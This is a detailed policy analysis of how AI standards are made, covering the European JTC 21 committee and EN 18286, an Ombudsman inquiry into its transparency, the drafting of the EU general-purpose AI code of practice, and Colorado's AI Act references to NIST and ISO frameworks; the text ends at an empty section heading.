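The enquiry vote lets national standards bodies reject a draft that the working group has approved. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. The national bodies then voted it down. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed on both the number of members and the weighted population, and drew 1,288 comments. The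 group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to discuss the points still in dispute.

Some of the committee's work will never have legal effect under the AI Act. In the same winter, for example, ISO/IEC 42001 went to enquiry for direct adoption as an ordinary European standard, and following an ordinary standard gives firms no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The European Commission sends observers to JTC 21, and told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered there, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn the experts when a draft looks unlikely to pass the Commission's later assessment, but they do not vote or draft text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

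The Commission's observers probably have more influence than their title suggests, because the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard. But refusing to cite a standard is a blunt sanction, because it leaves firms with nothing to follow. The Commission could write common specifications instead, but it said in its reply that it was not planning to do so at that stage.

### The faster procedure of October 2025

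By autumn 2025 the drafts were so late that the technical boards overseeing all CEN and CENELEC committees changed the procedure for JTC 21. On 30 September they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. In mid-October they asked the committee to have a small number of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the full working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed any draft that passed its enquiry to be published without the formal vote.

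Several committee members protested that a smaller drafting circle and fewer stages would weaken the principle of consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note on the dispute. Some drafters thought the change was likely to seriously harm standardisation. The delayed drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was hardest to reach. ETUC also reported concern among the experts and said the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan to take account of it.

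The standards bodies defended the decision in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They called it exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The working groups would still see every draft, they said, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They feared that the standards would otherwise not be ready by the last quarter of 2026.

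This answers the worry about openness better than the worry about consensus. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose an equality body notices during the enquiry that the bias standard doesn't account for people with two protected characteristics, such as older women. If the national bodies vote yes anyway, the standard will be published with that gap, and a provider could rely on that edition for years. The Commission might catch the problem before it cites the standard, but the equality body would have no further say.

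EN 18286 could not use this shortcut because it failed its enquiry. The committee first had to work through the comments, yet CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard less than six months after the enquiry closed. This is only one case, but it suggests that answering comments was not the main cause of the delay.

### Four funded organisations

EU law on standardisation provides for grants to organisations that represent interests the national delegations tend to miss. They are called "Annex III organisations", after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that sets their criteria. All four follow JTC 21. The table gives the average yearly grants that the European Commission reported to the Ombudsman. These grants cover the organisations' work on all standards, not just those for AI.

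| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
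| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year across all the subjects on which Europe writes standards. The largest goes to an organisation that represents small businesses, and the trade unions get less than a quarter as much. Other civil society groups also take part, including 5Rights, a children's rights organisation, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

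A seat in a working group lets these organisations argue over wording, and SBS chaired the group that wrote EN 18286, but a seat does not give them a vote. At a January 2026 event for the officers of CEN and CENELEC committees, ETUC (2026) explained that it can influence a vote only through the national bodies, and that it does not have an expert to send to each of the 34. It rarely uses its formal right to give an opinion, which it described as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". In its view, only professional standardisers can afford to participate.

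Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had already identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. The Commission points out that EU funding for the four organisations has grown since 2015 and covers most of their costs, but concedes that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold them back.

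### The complaint, and two counts of the membership

Corporate Europe Observatory began by sending the European Commission questions in December 2024. One was whether it was a conflict of interest for JTC 21 to have held a plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that the next plenary had been at a university in Bath.

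The group filed its complaint with the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that big technology companies dominated the committee and asked for a better balance of interests. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

As evidence, Corporate Europe Observatory used its own count. It identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% (about 13 people) came from civil society.

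In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. It said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Thirteen months before this reply, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Both claims rest on incomplete samples, and either majority could disappear once everyone is counted. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57 of them. In the extreme case that none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the corporate share of all experts could be as low as 36%. The questionnaire drew 146 responses from 195 eligible people, and ETUC cautions that nobody can fully guarantee that the responses are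 representative. In the extreme case that all 49 people who did not respond came from industry, the groups that the Commission added together could make up as little as 38%.

The two counts also grouped people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies with companies, whereas the Commission counted "independents" with civil society and academia. A self-employed consultant who advises a technology company could therefore have counted towards both majorities. The Commission's total also includes public authorities, which are neither industry nor civil society. Civil society could hold 9% of the seats and the Commission's statement could still be true.

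Even an accurate count would not show who edits the drafts, who attends every meeting, who pays the consultants or how the national bodies decide their votes. A company with offices in ten countries can try to get experts into ten delegations, which most charities lack the means to do.

The European Commission defends a large role for industry because the work is highly technical and firms are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include engineers, but a less convincing one for making them the majority on questions of values, such as how much bias a recruitment tool may have.

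### Two court rulings

The legal dispute depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction*, from 2016, began as an Irish dispute over building materials. The Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because such standards form part of EU law. The judgment also requires the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and to confirm that a final draft complies with the law before publishing the reference to it.

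The EU's law on access to documents requires the Commission to withhold a document if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. In its 2024 ruling in *Public.Resource.Org*, a case brought by Carl Malamud's organisation over free access to harmonised standards, the EU's Court of Justice found that there was such an interest in releasing the standards.

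Corporate Europe Observatory reasons that if the standards are law, the committee should write them under the same principles of openness as other lawmaking. The Commission considers a standard part of EU law only once it is cited, because a draft has no legal effect before then. Minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never become law. The Commission concludes that the 2024 ruling cannot create a public interest in disclosing any of this material, and that it must refuse requests for it because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

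The Commission is right that the judgment concerned finished standards. But finding one overriding public interest does not rule out others, and the effect of these standards on fundamental rights might be another. A bill before the European Parliament is public even though, like a draft standard, it has no legal effect.

The commercial argument also applies much better to draft standards than to a list of the experts' employers. National bodies sell standards, so a leaked draft might cost them money, but they don't sell the list, and publishing it would hardly reduce demand for the standard.

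Access after citation comes too late to change the text. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by letting outsiders read the draft and object. By then, however, the working group has made most of its choices, and outsiders cannot find out who argued for which.

### From the opening letter to the decision

Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so she examined how the Commission supervises them. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of the committee's members and their affiliations. She singled out the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content that the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", a position that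 seemed difficult to reconcile with the case law.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, and said that the complainant had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. It listed its powers:

- It issues the request for standards, and for AI it receives a progress report every six months.
- It assesses each finished standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which asks, for example, whether the tests are reproducible.
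- If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard after citation, it decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

It maintained that the technical content was the standards bodies' business, provided that the result met the law.

On confidentiality, the reply mostly described the existing rules. CEN and CENELEC's regulations restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without their consent. In an annex, CEN and CENELEC pointed to efforts on AI that went beyond their usual practice, including a public website and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

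Somewhat oddly, some Commission officials can apparently read committee minutes that the Commission does not regard itself as holding. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission answered that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet it had explained in January 2025 that the committee uploads its minutes to an online platform after each meeting, and it told the Ombudsman that five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders there. The platform would not have revealed the experts' affiliations, because it shows only which national body appointed each expert.

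Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. This is a fair objection to barring participants who have conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to publishing those conflicts. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

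By spring the Ombudsman was largely satisfied about monitoring and had noted the efforts to widen participation. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she turned to the remaining issues, mainly transparency. She observed that the Court had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might also cover minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness during drafting.

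The Ombudsman's decision is dated 25 November 2026. According to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. She still stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that will be key to carrying out EU law, and she made a series of suggestions.

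Two days later her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman, who cannot give the Commission orders, only asked it to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures. Corporate Europe Observatory lost on the charge of maladministration. It won some support for its argument about openness, but no right to see any document.

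### A proposal to change the law

The Commission may soon have stronger means of opening up standard-setting. On 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the decision, it proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The proposal would strengthen the obligations on European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can participate, and would add new duties of transparency and accountability, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also write the Court's rulings on free access into legislation, with dedicated repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law.

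With a repository, people would not have to file a request for each standard. The repository alone would not make the minutes or the list of experts public, so access to those would depend largely on how far the new transparency duties cover the drafting stage. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, calls for clearer governance of technical committees and easier public access.

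The same proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines and let other organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. The two aims may conflict, as they did in JTC 21, where the standards bodies saved time partly by using fewer drafters and holding fewer votes. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its remaining drafts under the current confidentiality rules.

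## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that firms use to build many of those systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. No European standard covered these models when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The EU instead had 13 independent experts write a code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

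The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who wrote the chapter had assumed it would bind only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models already above the threshold at about 33. The two figures may be compatible, since one company can have several such models. But the experts cited estimates that there would be hundreds of these models within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust the threshold.

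### Why the EU chose a code

The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. For high-risk systems, harmonised standards are supposed to provide such details. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by Laura Caroli, explains that this would not have worked for general-purpose models because AI safety was a young field, few providers had the necessary expertise, and the rules had to apply within 12 months of the Act's entry into force. EN 18286, a standard on the much more familiar subject of quality management, took almost 38 months.

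The idea of a code came late in the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and neither Parliament nor the Council suggested codes of practice in their first responses to ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing untested rules on developers of these models and proposed codes of conduct for the time being. The final Act contains a version of that proposal.

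The code is meant to be temporary. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes it as a bridge to harmonised standards. The Commission had not requested these standards when the code came out, and the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives their expected date as August 2027 or later.

### What the drafters borrowed

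At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers pledged to test their models before release and to stop development if they could not guarantee safety. Twelve companies then published "frontier safety frameworks", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Each framework describes how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger specific safeguards. Anthropic pairs each threshold with security and deployment measures, and Meta uses its thresholds to decide whether to release a model, withhold it or stop development. Lawmakers have begun to build on the frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one.

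The Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account. Soder and Prović find the main ideas of the safety chapter in the G7's code of conduct, British government guidance and the NIST AI RMF. They see the chapter more as an attempt to give legal weight to norms that companies and governments already shared than to export new European ones.

The other source was general risk management, as set out in ISO 31000, which suits any organisation, and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared these standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that the standards and the frameworks each lacked much of what the other had. If a new model answered 70% of a set of expert questions on handling dangerous viruses, that score might cross a threshold in a company's framework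 and trigger stronger safeguards. But the frameworks often don't explain why the threshold is where it is, or what the score implies about the likelihood and severity of a real attack. A company following ISO 31000 would work that out, but the standard offers no help in choosing the test. Neither ISO standard explicitly covers the reporting of serious incidents, which several of the companies provide for.

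The code combines the two approaches, as the table shows.

| Subject | Company frameworks | General risk standards | The code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A few risks chosen in advance | A systematic search for known and new risks | A systematic search plus a fixed list |
| Acceptable risk | Capability thresholds, often unexplained | Criteria linked to likelihood and severity | Risk tiers that the provider sets and must justify |
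| Serious incidents | Reporting channels at some companies | No explicit provision | Tracking, and reports to the AI Office |
| Revision | A promise of future updates | Continual improvement | A review at least every 12 months after release |

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory to the safety chapter adopts its own framework. In it, the company describes the points in development at which it will run quick tests, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier any of them has reached so far. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules,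 within five business days of confirming it.

The company decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the code it has to defend its choice to a regulator.

### Whether to standardise frontier safety now

Two Oxford-led papers discuss how formal standards could improve frontier AI safety. The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues ends with recommendations for future standards on managing frontier AI risks. The interviews by Roberts and Ziosi were about fairness in language models, but their paper draws wider conclusions about the role of standards bodies in governing advanced AI. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote both papers, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's rules on risk assessment, so the papers reflect an insider's view.

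There is a reasonable case for starting standards work now. Companies use different terms and structures for similar practices, which makes their frameworks hard to compare. Standards bodies have a settled vocabulary that they have tested in fields such as medical devices. They also have wide membership, with 45 participating countries and 25 observers on the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Roberts and Ziosi add that companies are less likely to produce good safety standards without outside pressure, because such standards mostly protect other people. In the early years of the internet, by contrast, newer groups of engineers displaced ISO because computers had to connect, which gave companies their own reasons to agree.

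The main argument against relying on ISO standards is that they are slow. Each takes between 18 and 36 months to write, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny and make it easier for one company to get its own text adopted. Interviewees also told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models were largely absent from the committees, so the committees might lack the people who know the models best. And a certificate for a model could lose its value soon after it is issued, because developers keep changing their models.

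This is why Roberts and Ziosi would limit ISO and IEC to well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to quicker bodies such as government AI safety institutes. On this view, a standard could already cover who signs off a release and how the company records the decision, but it should not yet prescribe a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

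This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves out thresholds, which are at the leading edge and matter most because they largely determine whether a framework protects anyone. As a partial answer, Ziosi and colleagues suggest that future standards require companies to justify each threshold and link it to likelihood and severity. Such a standard would not need revision every time someone invents a better test. It would also leave a regulator without a number to enforce, much as the Joint Research Centre expects of the standards for high-risk systems.

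### How 13 experts wrote the text

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions. It appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September.

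The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. Participants could comment on each draft in writing, usually within about two weeks, and ask questions in online meetings. The chairs also held separate workshops for companies that develop general-purpose models. The final text appeared more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

Nobody voted on the code of practice, so its chairs could keep a measure that most participants disliked. In JTC 21, by contrast, the national bodies could reject a draft, and did. The lack of a vote is a large part of why the code took only eleven months. It also makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result, because the AI Office picked the chairs and advised them on the law, the chairs drafted the text, and the companies could refuse to sign.

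### Large-scale discrimination, draft by draft

The first draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, mass persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination".

It makes sense to look for discrimination in the model itself because, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, every system built on a biased model can inherit the bias. If a model is biased towards stereotypically male names for engineering jobs, any CV-screening tool that uses it may be too.

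The second draft required providers to assess systemic risks, which still included discrimination, but only to consider additional risks. Google and Microsoft then sent member states papers, later obtained by campaigners, asking for the assessment of discrimination to become optional. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the two companies used identical wording.

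The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration", which providers had to assess only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CAIDP, a policy group that belonged to three of the working groups, protested that the draft had made fundamental rights optional. CDT, a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this made the code an outlier, since the Act itself acknowledges international approaches that treat bias and discrimination as risks. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected, and that the provider could refuse to tell firms further down the chain about the rest. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, would then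 have to find any bias in the provider's model on its own.

The final text has a compulsory list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but Measure 2.1 also requires each signatory to list other risks that its model could pose and determine which are systemic. The signatory must work from broad types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights, and the examples under those types include non-discrimination. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, which the third draft largely let it avoid. Unlike under the first draft, however, it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

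Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the companies got their way. The identical wording is strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from a common source such as a trade association. The change also came after the request, which is consistent with the Observatory's view. Discrimination remained in the second draft, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might not have got to the passages they left unchanged.

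The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also discriminate. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter called this link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. Anyone who read the Act that way might have moved discrimination even without input from Google. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters seesawed over systemic risk, which suggests that they found the question difficult.

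On the public evidence, the companies asked for a change and got most of it, but it is unknown whether they got it because they asked. The minutes of the provider workshops might help to settle this, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. The chairs cannot easily explain the change either, because they signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

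### Who had the drafters' attention

Civil society groups complained about the whole process. In the large meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops from October 2024, but civil society groups got only one workshop. It came after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

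In the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission justifies providers' larger role in drafting the code by saying that it is mainly addressed to them. The AI Act supports this, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society, academics and other experts only a supporting role. Providers also know best whether a test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society at all.

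That justifies the workshops but not the secrecy around them. The Commission had promised transparency about these discussions, and circulating the minutes would have done the providers little harm.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the numbers. Caroli reports that model providers made up 4% of the participants at the first plenary and the rest of industry 21%, while academics and individual experts accounted for more than two thirds. But participants did not vote, so their numbers mattered little. Caroli predicted at the time of the first draft that the most relevant exchanges would take place in the provider workshops, where model providers met the chairs without the other stakeholders.

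The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* gives very different figures, with nearly half of the participants from industry and 11% from civil society. The two sets of figures must be based on different participants or different categories, perhaps because one counts individuals and the other organisations. The total is also uncertain. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports more than 1,400 stakeholders, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports nearly 400 approved organisations.

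Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the other two firms also had ties to model providers. Their work included summarising participants' comments, which could affect what the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. The Commission had not replied to the group's questions by the time the group published.

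### Whether the code goes beyond the Act

Some lawyers thought the drafters had asked too much of the companies. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers argued that a code may clarify the Act's obligations but cannot add any. His main example was the third draft's requirement that providers of the most advanced models obtain an external risk assessment before release. The Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but does not require outside testers. Ebers also pointed to copyright measures that he found in neither the Act nor EU copyright law.

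He concluded that the Commission could not lawfully approve the draft. Approval would take the form of an implementing act, which under Court of Justice case law may not amend or supplement the legislation it implements.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider that considers external assessment excessive can show in another way that it complies with the Act. Ebers anticipated this reply and argued that the code would shape how the Commission reads the law for everyone, which is probably right. The final text is somewhat closer to his position. Soder and Prović report that it requires external evaluations only under specific circumstances, and that the drafters replaced earlier provisions on whistleblowers with a reference to existing EU law.

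His procedural criticism is less accurate. He wrote that the drafting took place without input from the European Parliament or oversight from member states. According to the Commission's timeline, the chairs were due to appear before Parliament in December 2024, and the AI Board, where member states sit, received regular briefings. He was right, however, that the process had no detailed rules of its own. The code rested on a single article of the Act, whereas the EU's standardisation regulation governs the work of CEN and CENELEC.

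The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objected to the final text, calling it a disproportionate burden on AI providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

### Endorsement and signatures

The Commission and the AI Board each assessed the code and judged it adequate, publishing their findings on 1 August 2025, the day before the rules began to apply. The Act allows the Commission to take a further step and give a code "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act, which is what Ebers had in mind. The adequacy assessments were not such an act, so the Commission endorsed the code without testing his argument. The endorsement also left some doubt about whether the code counts as "approved", the word the Act uses for codes that companies may rely on, although Commission guidelines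 treat the adequacy assessment as enough.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its obligations. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard such as EN 18286, because adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing also has practical advantages, since the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

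Twenty-six companies signed the code at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), and none was a Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

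Meta refused to sign the code. It had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, and its chief lobbyist had said it would stay out unless the text changed significantly. The Act still binds Meta, so the European Partnership for Democracy goes too far when it complains that a company of Meta's size can opt out without consequence. But Meta has avoided the code's specific commitments, and the AI Office has to judge whatever Meta offers instead, which takes more work than checking a framework against a known list.

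On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of the code's signatories to help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, so the signatories have regular contact with their regulator while it works out what the commitments mean in practice.

### Enforcement, and an open question about responsibility

The rules applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, it received information from providers and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August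 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has indicated that it still prefers to start with dialogue and will use its formal powers if that fails, partly because its capacity is limited. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A first review on that schedule would fall in mid-2027, around the earliest date for harmonised standards.

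In the meantime the Commission is trying to clarify the existing text. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 concern resources and a healthy risk culture. The study finds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification, and offers providers a detailed checklist for it, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

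Companies might understandably be unsure how to assign responsibility for AI risk. ISO 31000 holds top management accountable for managing risk and makes a separate body responsible for overseeing it. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies divide the work quite differently. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes certain decisions with the chief executive and shares plans with the board, while Google relies on a council and Microsoft on its executive officers. They also found little guidance on how to adapt such roles to a company for which advanced AI is one of many products. If an executive at such a company both runs the AI business and decides whether a model is safe to release, the AI Office needs to know whether that arrangement satisfies Measure 8.1. The checklist arrived nearly three months after the office gained the power to impose fines.

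## US state laws that refer to outside AI standards

Several US state laws refer to outside texts. This is much quicker than commissioning new ones, as the EU did to supply the detail that its AI Act leaves out. Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024, four weeks after a senator introduced it. The law offered legal protection to companies that followed the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Texas enacted a narrower protection in 2025. The same year, California required the largest AI developers to publish how they use standards, but did not name any.

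Colorado has since replaced its law, and the new one does not refer to any outside AI standard.

### Colorado's presumption and defence

The Colorado AI Act (*Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race or disability.

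The Act used outside standards to help define the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Each deployer needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the guidance in "the latest version" of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the uses of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. A deployer that met this requirement and the Act's others, including a yearly impact assessment, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. If the state attorney general sued, the state would have to produce evidence to overcome that presumption.

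The standards mattered more in the Act's affirmative defence, which would let a company escape liability for a violation. The company had to prove that it had discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and had then cured it. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the latest version of the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Instead of those two standards, it could comply with another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act, or with one the attorney general had designated.

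The "and" is strange because the clause on risk programmes lists the same two texts as alternatives. Read literally, it meant that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also had to follow the NIST framework to use the defence. The official bill page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the defence as requiring compliance with "a" recognised framework, so legislators probably meant that either would be enough.

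Suppose an employer in Denver with 200 staff used software to rank job applicants, and its yearly review found that the software unlawfully marked down people over 50. The employer would have had to report this to the attorney general within 90 days. If the attorney general sued, the employer could have shown that it had found and corrected the problem itself. Proving compliance with the standards would have been harder. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have helped only if the certified management system covered recruitment. NIST issues no certificates for its framework, so the employer would have had to write its own account of how it governs, maps, measures and manages risk, which the attorney general might not have found convincing. A vague standard usually helps the company because the regulator has to prove a breach, but here the employer had the burden of proof, so the vagueness could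 have hurt it.

The defence was also available only against the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act. A rejected applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the defence applied.

In May 2024, the month Colorado's governor signed the Act, the European Commission's AI Office was indicating that ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit the EU's law. Colorado's legislators accepted the same standard for a law against discrimination. They required any other framework to be at least as strict as the Act, but for the defence they did not apply that test to the two frameworks they had named.

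### Delay and replacement

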